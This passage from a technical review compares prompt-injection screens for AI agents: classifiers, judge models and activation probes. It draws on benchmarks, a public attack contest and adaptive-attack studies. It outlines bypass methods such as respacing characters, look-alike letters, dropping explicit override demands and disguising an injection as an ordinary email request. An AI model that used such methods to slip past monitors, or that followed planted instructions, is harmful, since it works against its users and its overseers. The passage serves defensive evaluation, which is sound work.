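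Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs, whether or not its training data included those particular attacks. Horizon-Labs fits this explanation, because its developers trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and Liu found no attack from any of the three test sets in the five relevant sources. However, the search could find only exact copies, and Horizon-Labs is also larger and newer than PIGuard and can process 2,048 tokens at once. Training one encoder on the same attacks in both forms would settle the question, but nobody has done this. Prompt Guard 2 is a partial exception, because it detected more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks even though Meta's model card mentions no training on agents' tool outputs.

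Based on earlier tests, a developer might well have chosen PIGuard. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) compared ten open detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables, and only PIGuard did well on both, with recall of 96% on emails and 94% on tables. The article calls it a strong guardrail against indirect prompt injection that still lets benign prompts through.

Liu disputes what the recall figures predict, but not the figures themselves, which are close to the 95.1% in the replay study. Mozilla.ai described the test as a task outside the detectors' training, but the audit shows this was wrong for PIGuard. BIPIA's texts also differ from the tool outputs that an agent's screen checks.

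Another problem is that Mozilla.ai took the harmless texts from WildGuardMix, a collection of chatbot prompts, so the test contained no harmless emails or tables. A classifier that flagged every email would have had perfect recall without losing any precision. Even so, PIGuard's published precision implies that it flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the article's description.

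### What false alarms cost in tasks

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short confirmation of the change, and PIGuard gives that confirmation an attack score of 1.00. If the software then stops the task, the bill goes unpaid even though there was no attack.

Liu counted a task as blocked if the screen flagged any of its clean outputs. If errors were independent and every task had the same number of outputs, the share of blocked tasks would be

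share blocked = 1 − (1 − f)^n,

where f is the false-positive rate and n is the number of outputs per task. AgentDojo's 339 outputs in 97 tasks make n about 3.5. The second version of ProtectAI's classifier flagged 30.1% of the clean outputs, so the formula gives 1 − 0.699^3.5, or about 71%. It actually blocked 69.1% of tasks. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%, the formula gives 1 − 0.994^3.5, or 2.1%, and Liu also measured 2.1%. That was two flagged outputs in two different tasks.

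| Screen | Clean outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, by the formula | Tasks blocked, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard blocked fewer tasks than the formula predicts, probably because its false alarms tended to cluster in the same tasks. Tasks also vary in length, which makes the actual share of blocked tasks somewhat lower than predicted even when errors are independent.

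False-alarm rates on ordinary prose did not predict results on tool outputs. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. Screens ranked similarly by false-alarm rate on the two agent benchmarks, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67. This is useful because a developer can measure false alarms on an agent's own tool outputs without collecting any attacks.

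Some of the false alarms come from formatting. AgentDojo's outputs label every value with a field name, and when Liu removed the names, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in recall at the default threshold. Telling Sheltron that a text came from a tool cut its false alarms on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. These changes are easy to make, but they didn't make up for the wrong training. Even without the field names, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

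A correct flag can also stop the agent from completing the user's task. AgentDojo includes a defence that runs a classifier on each tool result and, as *AgentArmor* (2025) describes it, aborts the agent when the classifier detects an injection. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) ran Prompt Guard 2 in an agent built on Gemma 4 12B, a small open model. Without an attack, the agent completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's tasks with or without the screen, as expected from a classifier that raises so few false alarms. Under attack, the screen cut the attackers' success rate from 39.5% to 16.1%, but it also cut the share of users' tasks completed from 64.0% to 42.9%. Presumably the blocked outputs contained information that the agent needed.

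Dhouib and colleagues also ran InjecAgent's tests, which have a base version and an enhanced version that adds an explicit demand to ignore earlier instructions. In an agent built on another open model, Nemotron 3 Nano, Prompt Guard 2 reduced the success rate of the enhanced attacks from 33.7% to 0.2%, but that of the base attacks only from 26.7% to 24.7%. Meta designed the classifier to detect explicit demands of this kind, so an attacker could avoid it by leaving them out.

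### Harmless requests and the user's own request

BIPIA sorts its attacks by goal. The group that most screens missed contains instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task, such as a line in an email that tells the assistant to answer a general-knowledge question. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA's own material, caught 93% of these. The first version of Prompt Guard was next with 39%, perhaps because Meta had trained that version to flag out-of-place commands as well as overrides. No other screen caught more than 20%.

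The other gaps differed by screen. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that changed the answer to the user's question but only 16% of one group of attacks involving code. The Qwen judge had roughly the opposite pattern. Testing on AgentDojo would not reveal such gaps, because all of its attacks are designed to make the agent take an action, such as sending money.

The wording of the judges' prompt may explain why they missed changed answers. The prompt does cover unrelated tasks, so the judges should have flagged those. But it also told them to let through ordinary requests between people, and a harmless request in an email looks very much like one.

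A developer might accept these misses, because an unwanted answer to a general-knowledge question does little damage. But the screen may be recognising dangerous or conspicuous content rather than instructions from a stranger. If so, it would probably also miss a damaging instruction that sounded equally innocent.

Giving the screen the user's request should help with this, since recognizing a task as unrelated requires comparing it with what the user wanted. Liu could test the effect directly only on Sheltron, and the results were poor. On AgentDojo, Sheltron's AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. At the default threshold, the false-positive rate on clean outputs more than doubled to 26.0% on AgentDojo and rose from 4.4% to 69.7% on τ-bench. Sheltron had probably never learned to use a request, so these results are weak evidence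 about a classifier trained to do so. The judges received the request in every test, so Liu's results don't show whether it helps them.

### A stronger judge on AgentDojo

Liu found that the judges did worse than the best classifiers on both agent benchmarks. But the judges were small models, and Liu presents them as a way to diagnose what the classifiers lack, not as a proposed defence. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, had already tested much stronger judges on AgentDojo.

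PromptArmor has a general language model check a tool's output for an injection and copy out any injected text. Software then finds that text in the output, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it. The agent receives the rest and continues its task. Shi and colleagues tested this on 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, with four styles of attack and GPT-4.1 as the agent's model. In the table, an attack counts as successful if any of the four styles achieved the attacker's goal.

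| Screen | False-positive rate | Attacks missed | Attack success | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 68.7% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 72.0% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 76.4% |
| ProtectAI classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% |
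| DataSentinel | 0.1% | 48.8% | 38.6% | 46.4% |

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the screen caught 99.9% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Horizon-Labs, the best classifier in Liu's study, caught 82.2% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The two studies used attacks that only partly overlapped, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. With any of the three newer models as judge, the agent also completed more of its users' tasks than with no screen, because the screen deletes only the injected text and leaves the useful part of the output in place. With Prompt Guard 2 as the screen, Dhouib and colleagues' agent completed fewer tasks than with no screen.

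GPT-4.1 caught nearly every attack when used as a judge but followed many of the same attacks when used as an agent. At least with fixed attacks, then, a model asked to look for an injection can often recognise one that it would otherwise follow. This partly answers the objection that a judge may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

The strength of the judge probably accounts for most of the difference between Liu's results and these. Shi and colleagues ran PromptArmor with three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, changing only the model's size. The 8-billion-parameter version missed 27% of attacks when it didn't write out its reasoning. Liu's Qwen judge, which is nearly the same size, missed 23% at its default threshold. So judges of similar strength did about equally well in both studies, despite the different prompts. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 missed almost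 no attacks and raised almost no false alarms.

The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, was too inaccurate to be useful in either mode. It flagged 63% of clean outputs when it answered directly and missed 76% of attacks when it reasoned first. Reasoning first lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's miss rate from 27% to 16%.

The wording of the prompt also mattered, at least for a weak judge. GPT-3.5 lacked knowledge of the term "prompt injection" and missed 60% of attacks with the basic prompt. When Shi and colleagues added a definition, it missed 16%, but its false-positive rate rose from under 0.1% to 11.2%. They report that newer models did equally well with different prompts.

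Memorisation could explain the good scores, since AgentDojo was public when the newer models were in training. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the beginnings of AgentDojo's texts and compared its continuations with the originals. Only 3.5% were close matches, so memorisation is unlikely but not ruled out. It is even less likely to explain the score of Liu's Llama judge, whose training data ends six months before AgentDojo's release.

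A more serious limitation is that AgentDojo's attacks are easy to spot. Most are labeled as an important message or a system message, or tell the model to ignore its instructions. The benign outputs are mostly plain records with few instructions. A strong judge can separate the two almost perfectly, but it may do worse on messier text.

### Judges and classifiers on web pages

Web pages are messier because they contain many legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text, as well as hidden fields and comments where an attacker could hide something. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, built a benchmark of 14,719 pages for the AI company Perplexity, which makes a browser with a built-in agent. They wrote the attacks themselves and gave both clean and attacked pages harmless features that resemble attacks. Their own detector is the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B,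 fine-tuned on the benchmark's training pages. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published scores.

| Screen | Design | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | narrow classifier | 22% | under 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | specialised safety model | 66% | under 1% |
| GPT-5 | judge | 79% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | judge | 80% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | judge | 87% | 27% |
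| BrowseSafe | fine-tuned language model | 84% | 2% |

GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 could reason before answering here. Sonnet 4.5 refused to classify 669 of the 3,680 test pages, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag. That is reasonable for a screen, since a developer would probably block the page, but some of the model's counted detections are therefore refusals rather than classifications.

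Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong general reasoning is more effective than the small specialised classifiers they tested. The results support this for Prompt Guard 2, but Meta designed it to catch explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, and only some of the attacks were of that kind. Across all the models, balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and the share of clean pages passed) averaged 85% on explicit commands and 75% on attacks written to blend in with the page.

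The fine-tuned detector's lead also depends on whether it was trained on similar attacks. Its F1 was 0.905 in the ordinary test. When Zhang and colleagues held back some kinds of attack from training, F1 on those attacks was 0.863, about level with the best judges. When they held back attacks in particular parts of the page, such as table cells or footers, it was 0.788, clearly below GPT-5's 0.855. The detector had no difficulty with websites that were not in its training data.

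In October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues, a group that included several of the same researchers, published a larger test in *BrowseSafe++*. They collected 38,675 attacks, 32,187 of them from live websites. Each attacked page has a clean copy that is identical apart from the injection, so a detector can't succeed by learning which topics or layouts go with attacks. They gave sixteen models the same prompt, without the user's request. They also trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a 0.8-billion-parameter classifier that outputs only a score. Its training rewards it for scoring each attacked page higher than its clean copy. The table shows results on the pages' HTML, with recall calculated from the published scores.

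| Screen | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, 0.8B (classifier) | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (judge) | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (judge) | 98% | 21.0% |
| Jev 1.13 (decision model) | 92% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (judge) | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (judge) | 98% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (judge) | 11% | 1.4% |

On these pages, stronger judges didn't always have an acceptable false-positive rate. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Liu used, missed nearly all the injections, and all the frontier models caught far more. But GPT-5.5 flagged one in five clean pages, while Opus 5.5 flagged only one in 25 and had correspondingly lower recall. The two models may be applying different thresholds to similar judgments. Chen and colleagues couldn't compare the judges at the same false-positive rate because each judge answered only yes or no. Jev returns a probability,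 but they left its threshold at 0.5.

The prompt may have caused many of the false alarms. It was a published excerpt of the earlier study's instructions that left out the steps for analysing a page. Chen and colleagues kept a pair of pages in the benchmark only if a language model, apparently Claude Sonnet 5, found the clean copy benign. When Sonnet 5 later served as a judge, it flagged 25% of the clean copies. If the same model did both jobs, only the change in instructions can explain so many flags.

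The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard, as BIPIA favoured PIGuard, because its 29,500 training pairs come from the same collection as the test pages. The judges also have an advantage, because Chen and colleagues accepted a live page as an attack only if three strong language models gave it at least four of six votes. Attacks that such models overlook are therefore mostly missing from the test, which makes the judges' high recall less impressive than it looks.

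BrowseSafe++ also confirms that recognising an injection and resisting it are separate abilities. Fifteen of the models also worked as agents on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked to classify it. A separate check by the agent's own model could therefore stop many injections that the agent would otherwise follow, if users could tolerate the false alarms.

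Chen and colleagues measured the effect of BrowseSafe-Guard's false alarms by placing it in front of an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The agent read pages as Markdown, a simplified text format on which the classifier is less accurate, and 6.9% of the clean pages set off a false alarm. The share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%, almost exactly one lost task for each false alarm. Many developers would probably prefer a stricter threshold, which lowers the false-positive rate on Markdown to 0.9% but also lowers F1 from 93.3 to 90.6. The classifier blocked 95% of the original attacks, but when an automated attacker had 64 attempts to revise each attack, the classifier reduced the success rate only from 94% to 84%.

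## A public contest against attackers who knew the screens

An automated attacker with 64 attempts got most of its attacks past BrowseSafe-Guard. People competing for prize money, with weeks to work and a description of each defence, should be harder to stop. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on such a contest, with 839 participants. The same people attacked a narrow classifier, an activation probe and a judge model, so the contest is probably the best comparison of the three against determined attackers.

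### An inbox with a planted email

Each participant wrote an email to an inbox managed by a simulated assistant. A simulated user then made a fixed request, such as asking for a summary of recent messages, and software gave the relevant emails to the assistant's model. The user never asked the assistant to send anything, but to win, the participant had to make it send a particular message to a particular address. This required the software to retrieve the participant's email, the screen to let it through, and the model to call its mail tool with the right recipient and content.

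At levels 1 and 2, the user asked for a summary of the two or ten most recent emails, which always included the attacker's. At levels 3 and 4, the user asked about a topic, so the attacker's email also had to rank among the ten most relevant. At level 4, the attacker also had to steal a profit forecast from another email by getting it included in the outgoing message.

The organisers, most of them from Microsoft, tested five defences. Three were screens: Microsoft's Prompt Shields, TaskTracker (the probe that looks for a change in the model's task) and a judge model. The fourth was Spotlighting, and the fifth combined all the others. Each level paired every defence with each of two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, for a total of 40 sub-levels across the contest.

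The organisers explained how every defence worked and pointed participants to the published papers. They withheld the assistant's system prompt, the exact delimiters and the name of the mail tool. After each attempt, participants learned which steps had succeeded, including whether a screen had flagged the email. Few real attackers get such direct feedback from a screen, but participants never saw the assistant's reply. Failed attempts carried no penalty, and a sub-level was worth more if few teams had solved it.

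Phase 1 ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 attempts. Phase 2 followed in March and April 2025 with 90,916. The two phases produced 208,095 distinct emails.

About 3,000 attempts in phase 1 succeeded, fewer than 1% of the total. In about 21,400 others, the model did what the attacker wanted, but a screen had flagged the email. The screens stopped roughly 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

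Attackers also seem to have found it hard to satisfy both parts of their condition. The model called the mail tool for about 19% of the flagged emails and only 4% of the unflagged ones. Part of this gap arises because the organisers counted every email sent against Spotlighting alone as unflagged. Almost none of those emails worked on Phi-3 above level 1, perhaps because the model could not process the altered text.

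### Three ways to measure a screen

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed 25,323 phase 1 emails that had made the assistant call its mail tool, and measured each screen's recall. They also calculated a team success rate for each sub-level:

team success rate = teams that solved it / teams that attempted it.

Their third measure was the average number of attempts a team made before its first success. The table gives team success for level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, and attempts averaged over all four levels.

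| Screen | Recall on replayed attacks | Teams that solved level 4 | Mean attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields (classifier) | 60.4% | 60.0% | 89 |
| TaskTracker (probe) | 76.1% | 44.0% | 159 |
| Judge | 99.4% | 31.8% | 506 |

Recall is measured per email, so it estimates how well a screen would do against a large stream of similar attacks. Team success is the share of motivated teams that got through at least once. The number of attempts shows how much work that took, which matters if a service can suspend a sender after a few flagged emails.

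The researchers did not rely on the share of attempts that succeeded, because teams often worked on one sub-level for a long time and then reused the winning email on others. Team success is also an imperfect measure, because different teams attempted different sub-levels, but the screens ranked in much the same order among teams that had solved several sub-levels.

The average numbers of attempts, 89 for the classifier and 506 for the judge, are rough. Their standard deviations are 426 and 948, so a few very persistent teams account for much of each average. The averages also leave out every team that gave up, and more teams failed against the judge, so the true difference in difficulty is probably larger.

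The recall figures, however, probably make the judge look better than it is relative to the classifier. On 1,000 real emails from the Enron archive, the classifier raised no false alarms, TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and the judge flagged 5.0%. For someone who receives 100 emails a day, the judge would block about five legitimate ones. For the replay, the researchers set the classifier's threshold at a very strict 0.99. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks, and a fair comparison would need the classifier's recall at a false-positive rate of 5%.

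Still, it is unlikely that the organisers favoured the judge on purpose, since the classifier that came last is Microsoft's own product.

### How almost a third of teams beat the judge

A recall of 99.4% means the judge missed about 150 of the 25,323 replayed attacks. An attacker needs only one miss. If every attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of getting past the judge, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

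1 − 0.994^n,

which is 45% after 100 attempts and 95% after 500. A team willing to send hundreds of emails could therefore expect to get through even if it learned nothing along the way.

The real contest was harder than this in one respect, because the 0.6% applies only to emails that already made the model call its mail tool, and most attempts failed to do that. This helps explain why two-thirds of the teams never solved the sub-level.

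But teams learned from failed attempts, since a participant who saw that the judge had flagged an email could change it and try again. One of the top teams found a structure that worked and had a language model write new emails around it, and about one in every 10 to 15 succeeded. That rate, 7% to 10%, is more than ten times what the judge's average recall would suggest, though the team did not tie it to a particular screen. Recall on other people's attacks is a poor guide to how well a screen will stop an attacker who has found a weakness.

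The replayed emails also came from all 40 sub-levels, and participants wrote most of them to beat something other than the judge. The replay was therefore largely a static test of the judge, and its recall was presumably lower on emails written to beat it.

### What a second screen adds

Suppose a developer runs both the classifier and the judge and blocks an email if either flags it. The classifier missed 39.6% of the replayed attacks and the judge missed 0.6%. If their errors were independent, the share that got past both would be

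0.396 × 0.006 = 0.0024,

for a combined recall of about 99.8%. The recall that Abdelnabi and colleagues measured was 99.6%.

That small difference means about 100 missed attacks instead of 60. The classifier caught 60% of all the attacks but only about a third of those the judge had missed. Because the published figures are rounded, the second share could be anywhere from 18% to 46%, which is still below 60%.

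So the two screens miss some of the same attacks, even though one is a small classifier and the other is a language model with a written prompt. Two of the leading teams reported that, during the contest, an email that got past the judge usually got past Prompt Shields and TaskTracker too. An email that reads like ordinary correspondence contains little that any of the three can detect.

Some of the overlap also reflects the contest's design. In a fifth of the sub-levels, an email had to beat every defence at once, so participants were looking for shared weaknesses. A real attacker facing two screens would do the same, so multiplying the screens' miss rates is a poor way to estimate how well they will hold up together.

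The error from assuming that screens fail independently grows with the number of screens. If the classifier, the judge and two versions of TaskTracker had made independent errors, the four combined would have missed about two of the 25,323 attacks. Their measured combined recall was 99.8%, which means they missed about 50. Two versions of the same probe are likely to make similar mistakes.

Combining defences was still worthwhile. With all of them in place, including Spotlighting, the share of teams that solved level 4 against GPT-4o-mini fell to 16.6%, about half the figure for the judge alone. But when a flag from any screen counted, the false-positive rate on the Enron emails was 10%, which the researchers consider too high for a deployed product without further calibration.

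Adding only the classifier to the judge looks like a better option. The classifier flagged none of the Enron emails, so the pair would have had the judge's false-positive rate of 5.0% while missing about a third fewer attacks.

### Phase 2, after both sides had adapted

For phase 2, the organisers updated Prompt Shields and ran TaskTracker on newer models. They added warnings to the assistant's system prompt and stripped out special tokens that attackers had used to imitate the start of a new message. They also gave a language model the emails that had got past the judge and used it to rewrite the judge's prompt.

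The phase 2 prompt gave the judge a long list of warning signs and an instruction to flag an email when in doubt. It also required the judge to write its analysis before its verdict. In phase 1, the verdict had to come first, so the analysis probably came too late to affect it.

Another addition was a blocklist of sentences from successful phase 1 attacks. To catch rewordings, the organisers had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each blocked sentence. They then turned the sentence and its paraphrases into embeddings and measured the distances between them. The software blocked a new sentence s′ if, for any blocked sentence s,

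distance(s′, s) ≤ θ(s),

where θ(s) is the largest distance between s and any of its own paraphrases. Each sentence therefore had its own threshold. The method is reliable for rewordings like those GPT-4o-mini produces, but it offers no guarantee against a person who deliberately writes something different.

Participants did write something different. The researchers replayed the 3,688 phase 2 emails that had triggered the mail tool, with these results.

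| Screen | Recall, phase 1 attacks | Recall, phase 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields, first version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Prompt Shields, updated | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| Judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3.5 MoE | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |

The updated classifier caught a smaller share of the new attacks than the old classifier had caught of the old ones. The judge's catch rate fell by about three percentage points, which means its miss rate rose almost sixfold, from 0.6% to 3.5%.

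TaskTracker improved, and its two newer versions overtook the judge, which counts against reading the contest as a simple victory for judges. A possible reason for the improvement, though only a guess, is that the assistant's stronger instructions meant an email had to pull the model further from its task to succeed, which is the kind of change TaskTracker measures. On the Enron emails, TaskTracker's Phi-4 version had a false-positive rate of 5.7%, close to the judge's 5.0%.

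Nobody in phase 2 beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences stacked. This is the most encouraging result in the contest, but the screens weren't the only reason for it. A leaderboard snapshot shows that three teams had beaten the full stack at level 1 when it protected Phi-3, so the protected model's own resistance mattered too. Phase 2 was also shorter than phase 1 and had about a quarter as many attempts. Because the organisers changed so much at once, nobody can tell which change helped most.

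### Ordinary email is full of requests

Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the classifier's poor results to the nature of email. The harmless messages in the simulated inboxes asked a professor to review a thesis chapter, confirm a conference talk or meet a student. One successful attack posed as a chatty note from a colleague who was in trouble with the boss, needed a confirmation sent to a contact and offered pizza and beer in return. All of these messages ask the reader to do something, so surface features such as commands or urgency don't distinguish the attack from the harmless ones.

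Attackers also seem to have moved in this direction as the defences improved. The researchers had a language model label the emails that had not triggered the mail tool, using "unclear" for possible attacks that addressed a person rather than the assistant. These made up 17% of labelled emails in phase 1 and 43% in phase 2.

The researchers suggest that a screen should consider who an instruction is addressed to, which actions fit the current task and whether the user asked for the action. The results are consistent with this. The judge's prompt explained that the assistant's job was to summarise email, and TaskTracker also takes the user's task into account. Both beat the classifier, which used only the text. But both also use much larger models, so it's unclear how much of their advantage came from context rather than better language ability.

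It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond email. Every attack had to make an assistant send a message, and a request would stand out more in other settings, such as a database that returns only numbers. Outside researchers can't run Prompt Shields under the same conditions because Microsoft hasn't released the classifier, although the organisers published its output for every submission.

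The models protected in the contest are now old, and newer ones resist these attacks better. When the researchers replayed attacks from the contest, GPT-4o made the unauthorised tool call 58% of the time, GPT-5 mini 47%, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort 23%. They also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques that had worked in phase 2. Of these, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2, but nobody revised the ones that failed. A screen in front of a newer model therefore has fewer dangerous emails to catch, but those that remain may be the hardest to recognise.

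### Adaptive tests of other screens

The contest fits the general finding of Nasr and colleagues that adaptive attacks can defeat most published defences. Their automated search, which received a detector's score after each attempt, succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI's classifier, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. Adding more detectors did not solve the problem.

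The researchers also ran their own contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants collectively solved all of them. Three of the four detectors were narrow classifiers and the fourth, Model Armor, is proprietary, so these results don't show whether a judge model would have done better.

Two studies from 2026 test a judge and classifiers against the same adaptive attacks. One of them, *AttriGuard*, adapts Nasr and colleagues' search and gives it 200 attempts at each of 61 cases from AgentDojo. The attacker also receives a description of the defence and information about what it blocked. The table compares the classifier PIGuard with the judge PromptArmor.

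| Screen | Protected model | Static attacks succeeded | Adaptive attacks succeeded | Median attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 52.5% | 4.5 |
| PromptArmor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 29.5% | 21.5 |
| PIGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 55.7% | 9.5 |
| PromptArmor | Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 41.0% | 65 |

As in the email contest, the judge was harder to beat but far from secure. The medians cover only the cases where the attacker succeeded, so they understate the effort, as the contest's averages do. With Gemini, raising the limit from 200 attempts to 500 broke only three more cases for PIGuard and one more for PromptArmor. Most of the cases that broke did so early, so a limit on attempts would have to be very low to help much.

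PIGuard also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks more than PromptArmor did. Without any attack, the Gemini agent completed 58% of its tasks with no screen, 54% with PromptArmor and 35% with PIGuard.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage for the judge. The attacker is a small language model that rewrites the planted text in ten styles. It makes the text subtler if a screen flags it and more forceful if the protected model ignores it. The table gives averages over 13 collections of questions, documents and code. The last column is the protected model's score on its normal task when nobody attacks.

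| Screen | Static attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Task score without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% | 0.74 |
| Prompt Guard | 25% | 92% | 0.66 |
| PIGuard | 22% | 79% | 0.72 |
| PromptArmor | 58% | 92% | 0.74 |
| DataSentinel | 12% | 45% | 0.55 |

DataSentinel resisted the attacks best of the four, but its false alarms lowered the model's normal score by about a quarter. PromptArmor already let most of the static attacks through, so its 92% figure is weak evidence of how an effective judge would perform against an adaptive attacker.

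The kind of attack may explain PromptArmor's poor result. The planted text was meant to make the model add an advertisement, a phishing link or a false error message to its answer, which is less conspicuous than an order to transfer money. When Geng and colleagues ran PromptArmor on AgentDojo, where the attacks are meant to make the model take actions, it cut the success rate of a static attack from 42% to 6%. They used it to protect a different model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

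They also tried planting false information that supported a wrong answer to the user's question. This attack succeeded 81% of the time with no screen, 74% with Prompt Guard, 81% with PIGuard and 82% with PromptArmor. Such text may contain no instruction, so a screen would have to check whether it was true.

Public contests have continued since LLMail-Inject. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring contest run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI developers. Participants plant instructions for frontier models that write code, operate computers and use tools. The report also describes a three-week bug bounty against production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Attacks on complete products are more realistic than attacks on a simulated inbox, but a successful attack alone isn't enough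 to tell how a different screen would have handled the same text.

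## Case reports: character spacing, encoding, paraphrase and instructions to the judge

Security researchers also publish individual bypasses, which they usually find by probing one product until something works. These reports rarely measure how often attacks succeed in general. They are more useful for explaining why a screen failed, which can suggest a repair.

### Characters that break up familiar words

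In July 2024, researchers at the security company Robust Intelligence changed the character spacing in 450 attacks and cut the first Prompt Guard classifier's detection rate from 100% to 0.2%, or one attack, according to SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*.

The researchers found a likely cause by comparing Prompt Guard with mDeBERTa, the encoder Meta built it from. Fine-tuning had changed how the model handled words such as "poem", which appears in a known attack, but had barely changed how it handled single letters, so the classifier had learned little about attacks split into small fragments. ChatGPT and Claude could still understand the altered text but refused to follow its instructions, so the test showed that the text could evade the screen but did not demonstrate a complete attack.

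Meta acknowledged the character-spacing weakness and changed the tokeniser in version 2. Meta's *PromptGuard 2* describes the change as a fix but gives no detection rate on respaced attacks. Simple spacing attacks probably work less well than before, but it is unclear how much of the weakness remains.

In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) later evaded six guardrails, including Prompt Guard and Microsoft's Prompt Shields, by changing characters and running automated searches for evasive wording. Success rates reached 100% in some cases. The study first appeared as a preprint in April 2025, so it probably tested Prompt Guard's first version and can't settle whether Meta's fix worked. The researchers also found that an attacker can use an open model to estimate which words matter most to a closed filter, so keeping a filter's parameters secret gives only limited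 protection.

Failures of this kind mainly affect small classifiers. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, found that many language models still perform well on text that people can hardly read, even when it contains several times as many invisible characters as visible ones. A judge built on such a model should cope better than a small classifier. But the attack is still worth trying because the protected model can read the text too.

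### Cleaning up characters before screening

Normalisation converts unusual characters to plain ones before the screen scores the text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, describes a typical sequence. The software uses a table to replace look-alike letters from other alphabets, converts typographic quotation marks and dashes, and strips accents. It then deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses repeated spaces.

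The table is needed because standard Unicode normalisation treats a Cyrillic letter and an identical-looking Latin one as different characters. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), look-alike letters fooled a detector of AI-written text 41% of the time, with or without normalisation.

Detectors of AI-written text face the same tricks as injection screens, and tests of these detectors provide some of the best measurements of how well cleaning text before classifying it works. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors. Invisible characters made one of them mislabel human writing as AI-written 98.5% of the time, and cleaning reduced this to 1.0%. Collapsing extra spaces restored every detector to at least 90% of its normal detection rate.

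The increase in false alarms depended on which table of look-alike characters the researchers used to reverse the substitutions. Unicode's full list reversed 98.0% of them, compared with 61.8% for a smaller table the researchers had curated. But the full list didn't restore detection, and it increased false alarms on unaltered human writing for four of the nine detectors, while the smaller table increased them for none. The full list probably also changes some ordinary letters and digits, so clean text no longer resembles what the detectors learned from. A developer should therefore run the cleaned version of ordinary traffic through the screen before relying on it.

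*DeBERTa-ConPara* recommends normalising text when the detector is in use but leaving the training data unchanged. Normalising the training data removes the altered examples that could teach a classifier to recognise attacks the normalisation table misses.

Normalisation added less than 0.5% to processing time in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injections in retrieved web content, though it could miss look-alike characters inside blocks of code. In *Baszta* (2026), six kinds of character change lowered a Polish safety classifier's average F1 by about 9 points, and normalisation recovered 6.9 of them. The researchers generated those changes themselves, and they caution that the result doesn't cover an adaptive attacker.

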